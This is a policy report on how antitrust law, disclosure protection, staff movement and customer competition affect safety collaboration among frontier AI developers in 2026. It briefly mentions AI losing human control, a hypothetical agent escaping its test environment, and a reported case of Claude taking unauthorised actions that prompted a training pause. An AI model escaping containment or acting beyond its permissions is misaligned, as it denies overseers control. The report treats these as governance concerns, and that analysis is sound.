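Critics also fear that the leading developers would use an exemption to protect themselves from competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request "a ruse". One of the Chamber's experts warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

A safety standard can exclude small developers without mentioning them, because they can least afford the testing. The test may be worth the money, but the large companies that design it have little reason to look for a cheaper one that works just as well. Cohere's Aidan Gomez had this worry when he complained about a "cartel".

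If a small group of developers share jailbreaks only with each other, outsiders' models may stay vulnerable for longer, and large customers may therefore avoid them. But opening the group to everyone would make leaks more likely. A broker could reduce this disadvantage to outsiders by admitting any developer that meets published security requirements, and by warning those outside the group about urgent flaws that affect them.

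A joint delay could also let the company with the best model keep its lead while its competitors waited, and all of them could spend less on training. It might be profitable even if it made nobody safer, so the companies' support for it would not show that it was necessary. A better safeguard would be to have an outside body judge whether the danger was real and how long it would last.

Keeping the present law does not guarantee an open market, which is a difficulty for this critique. The largest companies can afford antitrust lawyers and may go ahead with a collaboration that would frighten a smaller company. Clear guidance on what is allowed could help small developers most, as long as it covered technical safety work and excluded restrictions on output.

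### The Banks and Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026. Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, lead a House version. The sponsors presented the bill as a response to Chinese companies copying American models. In *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), Schiff's office cites Anthropic's finding that Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

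The bill would cover much more than copying. The text, in the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), defines the risks that companies could work on together:

- theft, copying or weaponisation of AI by China or certain other foreign states;
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
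- loss of people's ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI system;
- AI that improves AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these;
- dangerous unauthorised access to AI systems.

The first of its two exemptions would let companies exchange information or assistance about these risks. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so developers could pool computing power for a test or lend each other researchers. A company that received help would have to use it for security and have internal controls to limit other uses.

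Companies would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk. No more than an "insubstantial part" of their action could serve another purpose. Sharing a jailbreak would usually meet this test, but sharing a training technique that made models both safer and more useful might not. The bill would therefore do least for the findings that rivals already have most trouble sharing. Even sharing ways to detect copying could fail the test, because stopping it also protects the developers' revenue.

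The exemption would be an affirmative defence, so the companies would have to prove, on the balance of the evidence, that they qualified for it. It would improve their chances of winning a case, but a competitor could still sue and put them through expensive proceedings. The exemption would therefore give only partial relief to a company that fears an investigation more than a final judgement.

The second exemption goes much further than the sponsors' emphasis on espionage suggests. Companies could agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI if their only purpose was to reduce one of the listed risks. They would first have to give the Justice Department written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. They would not have to get its approval, wait for a reply or set an end date.

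The department could still obtain an injunction against an antitrust violation if the companies failed to prove their good faith and exclusive purpose, or if the department showed that their agreement was reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. For example, it might argue that a pause by American companies would help China deploy more dangerous AI. But if the companies proved their case, harm to customers alone would not be enough for an injunction.

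The bill expressly excludes price fixing, market division, monopolisation and boycotts from the first exemption. It has no such list for the second, although the "exclusive purpose" test should rule out most of this conduct. An agreement to limit the use of a competitor's allegedly dangerous model could still look much like a boycott. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by applying the same list to both exemptions.

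The bill would also require officials to withhold the notices from the public. Some secrecy makes sense, since a notice might describe a weakness that attackers could exploit. But customers and smaller developers might not learn that the leading companies had agreed to a delay, and so could not challenge it. Felstead wanted any output restriction to be transparent and time-limited, and the bill requires neither. Congress could keep the technical details secret while publishing the companies' names, the general reason for the delay and its end date.

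The bill has broad support from industry and policy groups. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, quotes a Google executive who welcomed clear rules for sharing threat intelligence. Health-ISAC, which shares security information among health organisations, said the bill would help protect patients. Gale Slater of American Compass, a conservative think tank, acknowledged that sharing between rivals could threaten competition but thought the exemption was well designed to limit that risk. Most of these endorsements are about sharing information, so they are weaker evidence of support for joint delays.

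### Was it in the defence bill?

The sponsors first tried to attach the exemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. Latta offered an amendment to the House version in June, according to the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. Schiff and Banks submitted theirs to the Senate version on 13 July.

Reports differ on whether senators then secured the exemption. The headline of Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, describes an attempt, but the article opens by saying that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption in the legislation earlier in the year. The Congressional Record for 13 July, on the page that opens with *Senate Resolution 801* (2026), shows only that the Senate ordered their amendment "to lie on the table", which means that it was available for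 later consideration, not that the Senate had adopted it.

The Senate could not vote on the amendment that week because it failed to open debate on the defence bill. The vote on 14 July was 50 to 46, short of the 60 needed, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House passed its own version on 22 July, and the sponsors introduced their separate bills the next day. The reports may differ because the senators had persuaded negotiators to include the exemption but never got a vote on it.

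The wording also changed in July. The Senate amendment would have exempted exchanges of information or assistance for "coordinating strategies" to delay AI. The separate bill would let companies "coordinate or enter into agreements" to delay it, which makes clear that the exemption covers the delay itself as well as the discussions beforehand.

As of 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had not released the final defence package, though people familiar with the talks expected it within days (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*), so it was unclear whether the exemption would become law through the package. The separate Senate bill had gone to the Judiciary Committee. Bills that have not passed when a new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

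Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats plan wide-ranging investigations of technology companies, which may make them wary of an exemption that those companies support. But Whitesides now co-chairs a new cross-party House group on AI safety and would be well placed to revive the bill.

### Protecting what companies disclose

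An antitrust exemption protects companies from one type of lawsuit. It does not stop someone from using a safety report to argue that a company misled its customers or released a product it knew to be dangerous. A developer deciding whether to describe a serious failure will want to know who can read the report and what they can do with it.

A developer can use a confidentiality agreement to bar competitors or government testers from publishing what it tells them, but the agreement does not bind people who never signed it. Federal agencies must also follow the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government records. They can withhold confidential business information, but they may have to defend that decision in court.

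The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides stronger protection for information about cyber threats and defences. Companies can exchange this information without breaking antitrust law. If they share it with the federal government under the Act, officials must withhold it from public records requests, and the companies keep any legal privilege over it, such as the confidentiality of a lawyer's advice. Federal and state authorities generally cannot use it to regulate a company's lawful activities or bring an enforcement action over them, but they can use it to prosecute certain crimes and to inform new cybersecurity regulations.

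The Act fits some AI findings better than others. The flaws that let testers take control of another user's OpenAI agent were weaknesses in a computer system, so a report about them would probably qualify. A finding that a model gives useful advice on growing a dangerous virus might not, because nobody has to attack a computer for the model to cause harm. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers relevant exchanges between AI developers, but would prefer that Congress add AI to it explicitly or pass a new law.

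The Act's protection from lawsuits also generally depends on companies sending information to the government through a system run by the Department of Homeland Security. A developer that reported a flaw only to CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, might not receive that protection. CAISI could help by telling developers which findings to send through the Homeland Security system.

Developers cannot rely on the Act for long, because Congress has extended it only to 11 December 2026. If it lapses, information already shared will stay protected, but information shared afterward will not. Repeated short extensions are a poor basis for a standing arrangement, since companies would have to review their legal position before each deadline.

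The Banks and Schiff bill would fill only part of this gap. It would protect the notices that companies send to the Justice Department before a joint delay, and officials could use them only when seeking an injunction. It would not give similar protection to an ordinary safety report to CAISI, or give companies a defence against a consumer-protection case.

Two current cases could test how much protection developers have in practice. The FTC is investigating AI developers and can demand documents from them. California has sued OpenAI and can ask a court to order the company to hand over relevant records. Neither would need CAISI's copy of a report if the company had kept its own records of the same problem.

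A promise that CAISI will not pass reports to other agencies therefore protects companies less than it may seem to. If an engineer's notes record that an agent has escaped from its test environment, and the company sends CAISI a report based on them, a confidentiality rule might keep investigators from using the report, but they could still ask for the notes. Protecting the notes as well would go too far, because a company could then hide evidence of negligence by reporting it to a friendly agency.

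A better rule would protect the act of reporting without excusing the conduct reported. Aviation has similar limits on using safety reports to punish people. For AI, the rule could bar investigators from using a voluntary report as evidence or as the reason for opening a case, but let them pursue facts they found independently. A developer would then be no worse off for having reported a problem, and people harmed by its models could still sue.

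The FTC enforces both antitrust and consumer-protection law, so it may be investigating the models of a company that asks it for advice on a safety collaboration. A developer might reasonably prefer to approach the Justice Department instead, or to say as little as possible. The FTC could reduce this concern by promising that staff who advise on collaborations will not share what they learn with its consumer-protection investigators.

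If the FTC or California brought a case using something a developer had voluntarily told government testers, other developers would probably report less, even if the case was justified. If they relied on other evidence, companies would have some reason to trust the existing arrangements. That trust would still depend on the restraint of particular officials, and a later administration or another state could act differently. Only Congress could give developers a lasting promise that binds federal agencies and the states.

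## How does competition for researchers affect collaboration?

Safety knowledge also reaches competitors when researchers change jobs, even if the companies have no agreement to share it. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and took years of experience with him. Employers try to keep such people and protect company secrets, which can make them wary of letting staff work with a competitor's researchers.

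### What researchers take with them

Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, distinguishes information, which anyone can write down and send, from tacit knowledge, the skill and experience needed to make an idea work. Tacit knowledge spreads best when the people who have it move. For example, someone who has run a safety test a hundred times knows which results to distrust, while someone who has only read a paper describing the test may not.

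How often people change jobs depends partly on the law. A non-compete clause stops an employee from joining or starting a competing business for some time after leaving. California bars these clauses, while Massachusetts enforced them when Gilson compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology district outside Boston that fell behind it. The scholar AnnaLee Saxenian had credited Silicon Valley's success to a culture in which engineers changed jobs often and spread what they knew. Gilson argues that the law helped create that culture. California's rule dates from the 1870s, so legislators cannot have adopted it to help technology companies.

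The rule also solved a problem that companies would have struggled to solve themselves, because each gains from hiring its competitors' engineers but would rather keep its own. Mobility may make the region more innovative while sometimes working against individual firms (Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, 2002).

In *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, Almeida and Kogut (1999) used patent citations to trace how knowledge of important semiconductor inventions spread, and they followed the inventors from firm to firm. They found that knowledge stayed local only in some regions, especially Silicon Valley, where engineers' moves between firms helped spread it. However, patents record only part of what engineers know, and AI developers patent little of their safety work.

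Most frontier developers have their main offices in California, where courts generally do not enforce non-compete agreements. Google DeepMind is based in London, where courts can enforce reasonable ones, so its knowledge may spread to competitors more slowly.

Job moves are a poor substitute for a broker when a finding is urgent. A warning about a new jailbreak should reach every developer within days, but a researcher who changes jobs brings knowledge to only one company, at a time that suits the researcher. The researcher also has to keep the former employer's secrets, so job moves spread general skills much more freely than news of a particular flaw.

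### Pay and moves since 2025

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, measured how many of each company's recruits were still there after two years. Fortune (2026) reported figures from Zeki, a data company, on how many researchers and advanced engineers each company hired for every one who left.

| Company | Recruits still there after two years | Hires per departure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
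| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures had been about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. But the ratio reflects growth as well as loyalty. If two companies each lose ten people, and one hires 220 while the other hires 20, their ratios are 22 and 2.

Movement between the companies also favored Anthropic. According to Fortune (2025), SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and almost 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* quotes SignalFire as saying this was partly to be expected, because Anthropic was the fashionable young company and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving team.

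Uneven movement of researchers between developers can concentrate safety expertise as well as spread it. If the people who care most about safety gather at one developer, the others learn little from it and have fewer specialists who could use a competitor's findings.

Some pay offers in 2025 reached nine figures, spread over several years. The largest reported package was Andrew Tulloch's at Meta, worth an estimated $1.5 billion over six years. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that he was leaving for Anthropic, according to *Звезду ИИ-отрасли не удержал рекордный контракт на $1,5 млрд* (2026). Neither he nor the companies had commented. ynet's *מה באמת קורה בתעשיית ה-AI* reports that he had been at Meta for less than a year.

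Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers, so money is not the only factor in competition for researchers. But 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) reports that he has since warned colleagues that more and more people were joining for the money.

People also leave Anthropic. *Claude Codesta vastannut pomo loikkasi OpenAI:lle* (Dawn.fi, 2026) reports that Cat Wu, who ran Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, went to OpenAI in November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's expected stock market listing. Lilian Weng, who once led safety work at OpenAI, reportedly returned there in July to lead research on AI that improves itself, two days after leaving the start-up Thinking Machines.

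### Why employers become guarded

A joint project lets a competitor's managers watch a researcher at work for months. This adds little to the risk of losing famous researchers, whom every recruiter already knows. It adds more for engineers whose valuable work nobody outside the company has seen.

A developer can protect itself by sending people it could do without, but they may lack the experience that would make the project worthwhile. SEMATECH's leaders had to persuade members to lend their best engineers for much the same reason. Judging by the 2025 figures, a joint project would have put DeepMind and OpenAI at greater risk of losing researchers to Anthropic than the reverse.

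Companies also go to court. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of about 20 early engineers on its Grok model. According to The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025), xAI accused him of copying confidential files and hiding that he had done so, around the time he received about $7 million for his shares and accepted a job at OpenAI. Li did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

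xAI also sued OpenAI, claiming that it had poached staff to obtain trade secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case in February 2026. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" and instead pointed to eight employees who had left at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

In some states a company can argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar job. Gilson warned in 1999 that this doctrine could turn trade-secret law into a non-compete imposed by judges. California rejects the doctrine, as Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* explains, so xAI had to show what OpenAI itself had done.

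xAI tried again with a narrower claim, that Li had revealed some of Grok 4's training methods in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed the case again on 15 June, this time without letting xAI amend its complaint. She held that asking a new recruit about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). She also held that a company does not unlawfully acquire a secret merely by hearing it. OpenAI then asked for more than $1 million in legal fees.

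These rulings protect the company that hires a researcher better than they protect the researcher. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* points out that a candidate who volunteers a former employer's secrets may still be liable. A researcher who leaves a developer knowing about an unfixed flaw in its safeguards, and who suspects that the new employer's models share it, is safest saying nothing.

US law protects people who confidentially give a trade secret to an official to report a suspected crime or other legal violation. Most weak safeguards break no law, so this protection usually wouldn't cover someone who reports one. Developers could promise not to sue current or former staff who report a serious safety flaw to CAISI, which could then warn the other companies without naming the source. This would do developers little harm if CAISI kept the reports secure.

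### Promising not to recruit

Developers that fear poaching might want to promise not to hire one another's staff. Such agreements are generally illegal because employers compete for workers just as they compete for customers, and agreeing not to compete holds down pay and keeps people from better jobs.

In September 2010 the Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar. It alleged that pairs of these companies had agreed not to "cold call" each other's employees, that is, not to approach them about jobs they had not applied for. The agreements covered all employees and had no time limit. The department argued that they were illegal in themselves and were not necessary for any joint project. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing and accepted a five-year ban on such agreements. Employees then sued, and the companies, along with Lucasfilm, settled for about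 $435 million. Since 2016 the department has said that it may bring criminal charges over such agreements when they are not necessary to a legitimate collaboration.

The 2010 settlement still allowed narrower no-poaching promises within a genuine collaboration. A promise could cover only staff directly involved in the project, and it had to identify them and have an end date. Two developers building a joint test might therefore agree not to approach each other's ten project members until the test was finished. They would need legal advice, since California law strongly disfavors limits on workers' movement.

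A promise not to approach another company's researchers is easier to defend than a promise not to hire them, because researchers who want to leave can still apply. Employers would get less protection, but researchers would have less reason to worry that joining the project would limit where they can work. A government broker can also promise not to recruit from companies that lend it staff, but it has no power to authorise a wider agreement among those companies not to recruit from each other.

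### The institutes as employers

CAISI and UK AISI compete with AI developers for the same researchers but have far less money. The maximum salary on ordinary US federal pay scales is a little below $200,000 a year. UK AISI advertised most of its research jobs in 2025 at roughly £65,000 to £145,000. Each year, Tulloch's reported package would have paid him nearly 17 times CAISI's entire 2026 budget.

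The institutes have still attracted people with experience at developers. UK AISI recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as its chief scientist, and Jade Leung, previously at OpenAI, as its chief technology officer. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, later became head of safety at the US institute. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, moved the other way, joining Anthropic in 2025. A broker's senior staff may therefore have worked for a developer or may soon do so, though these cases don't show how often staff leave.

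Researchers who have worked at AI developers are useful because they know how developers train models and where test results can mislead. A tester who has never seen a large training run may not know what to ask for. But a developer may hesitate to show an unreleased model to someone who recently worked for a competitor. The White House's removal of Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, also made experience at a developer a liability for anyone considering the job of director.

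A tester who hopes to work for a developer might soften a damaging report, or might equally try to find a serious flaw, which is one of the best ways to impress a future employer. Federal ethics law deals with some of these conflicts. Officials have to sell shares in a company or stay out of decisions that would affect its value, and after leaving they can never represent a new employer before the government on a specific matter they handled. Confidentiality duties should stop testers from revealing a competitor's secrets, but testers will still remember which attacks worked.

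Christiano's recent move shows that it is hard to judge someone's neutrality from their employer. He has joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety and security committee while also advising CAISI, which tests OpenAI's models. A competitor could reasonably object to him holding both roles. Yet according to ynet, he used the announcement to warn of a real risk of catastrophic loss of control and said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce it enough.

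### Lending, training and paying people

Under a secondment, a developer lends a researcher to an institute or joint project for a fixed time. This could give a broker current expertise that it cannot afford to hire, but it also creates suspicion when the researcher returns to the developer.

Apple and OpenAI, which had worked together to put ChatGPT into Apple's software, are in a similar dispute. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 for allegedly stealing hardware secrets. OpenAI denies this and countersued on 27 November. It says that one employee came from Apple, stayed for six months and went back with confidential information about OpenAI's future devices (The Straits Times, *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*). OpenAI suggests he may have joined to take documents. Apple calls the counterclaims an attempt to distract from its own case (Larson, *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade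 secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions*). Neither side has proved its allegations, but a researcher returning from a six-month secondment could face the same accusation.

A cooling-off period would reduce this risk. For some months after returning, the researcher would not work on products that could benefit from what they had seen. The period could be fairly short, since details about a particular model go out of date quickly. Even so, with a one-year secondment followed by six months of restricted work, the developer would lose 18 months of a researcher's normal output, and few developers would accept that for their best people.

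It would be cheaper to keep secondees away from competitors' confidential models. They could work on general test methods or software for isolating agents, then return to any job without a cooling-off period. The institute's permanent staff would test the unreleased models. The institute would lose some of the secondees' value, because testers most need recent experience when attacking a new model.

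Shared fellowships avoid the difficulty of borrowing leading researchers. Several developers could pay into a fund for early-career researchers, who would split their fellowship between an institute and one or more companies. Fellows would learn how different organisations run evaluations and could take that skill from one to another. Companies would also have a selfish reason to contribute, since they would get a chance to recruit people they had helped train. However, junior researchers are less likely to see a developer's most sensitive work or to persuade its managers to change anything.

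Higher public pay would help an institute most directly. Giving 30 technical staff an extra $300,000 each would cost $9 million a year. That is 60% of CAISI's 2026 budget, but only 11% of the $84 million that IFP wants Congress to provide. The institute would still pay much less than a developer, but it would not have to match the largest offers because some researchers care about things other than pay. Jacob Coxon, for instance, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over safety, giving up shares he would have received two months later, according to ynet.

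Unlike any developer, an institute can offer researchers access to several companies' models and to classified knowledge. It also has to be a stable place to work. CAISI had trouble keeping a director in 2026, so higher pay alone might not attract many people. Fixed terms of three to five years, which DARPA uses for its programme managers, could make departures less disruptive because everyone would expect them.

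### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking Washington for tools to pace automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day. The number passed 1,200 the next day and later passed 1,300.

An unofficial copy of the first day's list of signatories in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from all other companies combined, including xAI. Among them were the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and a vice-president for safety at Google. Although their companies compete, the signatories agree on a problem and are willing to appear together in public.

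The letter is weaker evidence of a working network. People can sign the same website without speaking to each other, and they don't have to share safety findings to sign. The signatories were volunteers, almost half of them from one company, so their views may not be typical of the industry. Most of them were not defying their employers either. Amodei signed the letter himself, and OpenAI endorsed it as a company, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Even so, 267 people signed anonymously, which suggests that some worried about the consequences.

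It also asked very little of the developers. Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it did not call on any company to slow down at the time. Agreement among employees also does not protect a company that slows down alone from falling behind its competitors.

An earlier letter from 2026 may be better evidence of loyalty across companies. Nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI, after the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for refusing. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, both companies were reportedly negotiating for the work Anthropic had turned down. So the signatories were siding with a competitor against their own companies' commercial interests.

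Researchers who can easily find another job have some power to press their employers for safety. If several of them want to compare findings with people elsewhere, their managers may allow it to avoid losing them. A broker could use the July list to find researchers at different companies who work on the same problem, and ask their employers to let them meet. Recruiters can use the list too, since it gives the names and employers of 867 people.

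## How does competition for customers affect collaboration?

A developer that joins a joint safety project can lose sales as well as staff. The project may delay a release, expose a flaw that puts buyers off, or give competitors a technique that buyers would have paid for. But customers can also push developers to cooperate, because customers want test results they can compare.

### Deadlines and admitted flaws

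If a developer with $20 billion in annual sales expects a new model to raise them by 5%, each month of delay costs it about $83 million in sales. Two developers that want to test each other's unreleased models need a time when both have one ready, and the one closer to launch loses sales while it waits for the other.

The best evidence that launch schedules shorten testing comes from a single company. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate its newest models, down from months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some dangerous abilities were found only two months into the work. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Short schedules probably affect joint tests more, since the companies first have to agree on methods and arrange access. But there is no well-documented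 case of developers dropping a joint test to meet a launch date.

Developers do sometimes accept delays. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic temporarily stopped some training after three incidents it had disclosed in July, and OpenAI had also paused some work. Anthropic's pause also covered outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking ability, which temporarily reduced how much testing outsiders could do.

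If every developer had to allow the same time for testing, none would fall behind its competitors by waiting. The American AI Security Act, a House bill introduced in November 2026, would give the NSA 30 days to review each covered model before release, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If five developers each released four such models a year, the reviews would take 600 days, so a team that reviewed one model at a time would soon have a backlog. If the government missed its deadline, developers could release the model anyway, and an understaffed reviewer would have delayed it without finding anything.

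Developers can also lose sales by admitting a flaw, partly because buyers can't easily tell a careless developer from a thorough one. Suppose two models each have 20 serious flaws. One developer searches hard and reports 15, while the other reports five. A buyer who compares the two reports may choose the second model, although it has 15 flaws that nobody has found.

There is little public evidence of how often developers lose customers because they disclose incidents. Anthropic disclosed its incidents in July 2026 and still listed on Nasdaq in November. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) calls the listing one of the largest in history. Investors evidently did not think the disclosures had ruined the business. Anthropic could still have lost particular contracts, and fast-growing demand for AI would make such losses hard to see.

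### What buyers will pay for

Suppose a developer finds a training technique that makes its agents much harder to hijack, and expects this to win it $40 million in contracts. Sharing the technique would lose it that advantage, but would also reduce the chance of an industry-wide accident that might cost it $500 million. If sharing lowers that chance by one percentage point, the developer gains $5 million on average and loses $40 million. The chance would have to fall by eight percentage points for the developer to break even.

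Few customers, however, choose a model because it has a safeguard that stops it from helping someone make a weapon, so a developer loses few sales by telling competitors how the safeguard works. A broker may therefore find that developers are most willing to share the kind of research that customers do least to fund.

It's hard to show that developers withhold techniques because buyers value them. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement leaves out training techniques, which fits this explanation, but the Forum's members may instead want to protect their models' abilities.

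Buyers have a clearer interest in common tests. The US government already assesses the security of cloud services through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), and many agencies can reuse the results. Claude received one of FedRAMP's highest authorisations in June 2025. A similar scheme for the behaviour of AI models would save developers from answering different questions for every customer, which would give them a commercial reason to help write the tests, but they would also be tempted to train their models to pass them.

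A serious accident at one developer could in theory reduce demand for everyone's models. The usual comparison is Three Mile Island, but American utilities were already cancelling nuclear reactors before that accident, so it's hard to say how much difference the accident made. The AI incidents of 2026 did not cause an obvious collapse in demand. Customers may also respond to an accident at one company by switching to its competitors, which gives those competitors less reason to help prevent accidents.

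### When Anthropic cut off OpenAI

On 1 August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude's application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software use the model. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with OpenAI's own models on coding, creative writing, and safety-related prompts on topics such as self-harm and defamation. Anthropic's commercial terms prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing products and from reverse engineering it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

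Anthropic also complained that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before GPT-5 launched. Accounts differ on how they used it. Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, writes that they used it to test GPT-5, while The Decoder describes internal testing before the launch.

OpenAI replied that comparing models was standard industry practice and helped improve safety. It called Anthropic's decision to revoke its access disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*, which quotes WIRED's original report, Anthropic said OpenAI would keep access for "benchmarking and safety evaluations" but did not make clear how this exception would work.

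OpenAI and Anthropic agreed, at least in public, that safety testing should continue, but a safety test can also help a company compete. If OpenAI learns that Anthropic's Claude handles questions about self-harm better than its own model does, it can make its model safer and also remove a reason for customers to prefer Claude. Anthropic can see the questions OpenAI sends, but not how OpenAI uses the answers.

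The dispute did not end their cooperation. Almost four weeks after the cut-off, they published the results of testing each other's models. They had finished the tests before the cut-off, though, so the publication doesn't show whether OpenAI could have run them under the new restrictions.

A separate account for safety testing would make the exception clearer. The companies could agree on the subjects in advance, exclude coding and other ordinary product features, and ban training on the answers. They could also limit the number of questions. Anthropic's misuse scores in the 2025 exercise were based on about 52,000 conversation turns, while the Chinese laboratories it accused of copying Claude had collected more than 16 million exchanges. A limit between those numbers would allow a thorough test and make copying much harder. It would do little to stop a competitor from comparing products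 before a launch, which may take only a few thousand questions.

A government tester that gave each company only its own results would avoid more of the problem, but each company would learn less from what its competitor did well.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic withheld the model from public release and offered it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. The 11 launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

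Anthropic's argument was about timing. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, the company said Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It expected similar abilities to spread before long, possibly to people who would misuse them. If everyone had received the model on the same day, attackers could have started looking for flaws as soon as defenders did, and an attacker may need only one that defenders haven't fixed.

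By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, roughly 200 per partner, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then invited about 150 more organisations, provided they met its security requirements. The count comes from Anthropic, and the number of flaws fixed would better measure how much safer the partners had become. Even so, the count supports the claim that early access helped defenders.

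The same access can be a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and could use Mythos to improve them before competitors outside the project could. Anthropic introduced its model to about 200 organisations that might become long-term customers. Two of the launch partners, Amazon and Google, were also major investors in Anthropic.

This doesn't show that Anthropic chose its partners for commercial reasons, since any sensible list would include companies whose software runs on most of the world's computers. But a smaller security company can't judge whether Anthropic treated it fairly without knowing the admission criteria, and the complaint resembles the one critics make about a safety "cartel". The advantage could also last. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that the company has limited later versions of Mythos to vetted organisations too.

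Google was the only other frontier developer among the named partners, which did not include OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the whole industry. Lessons about software flaws could help those three companies secure their software, but would not help them prevent their own models from assisting attackers. A government broker could publish criteria for early access and make sure that competing developers' security teams can meet them.

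### The Pentagon's quarrel with a supplier

Four frontier developers won Pentagon contracts in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. One was Anthropic, whose models the military was already using for classified work. Anthropic's terms prohibited using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without human control.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said its training and testing showed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that in surveillance work the model might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. The Pentagon thought the military should decide which uses of its tools were safe, and that no supplier should have a veto.

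Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. When it refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had never given to an American company.

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked these measures on 26 March. She accepted in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and find another supplier, but she thought the wider measures were probably an illegal punishment for criticising the government in public. She delayed her order for seven days so that the government could appeal, which it did.

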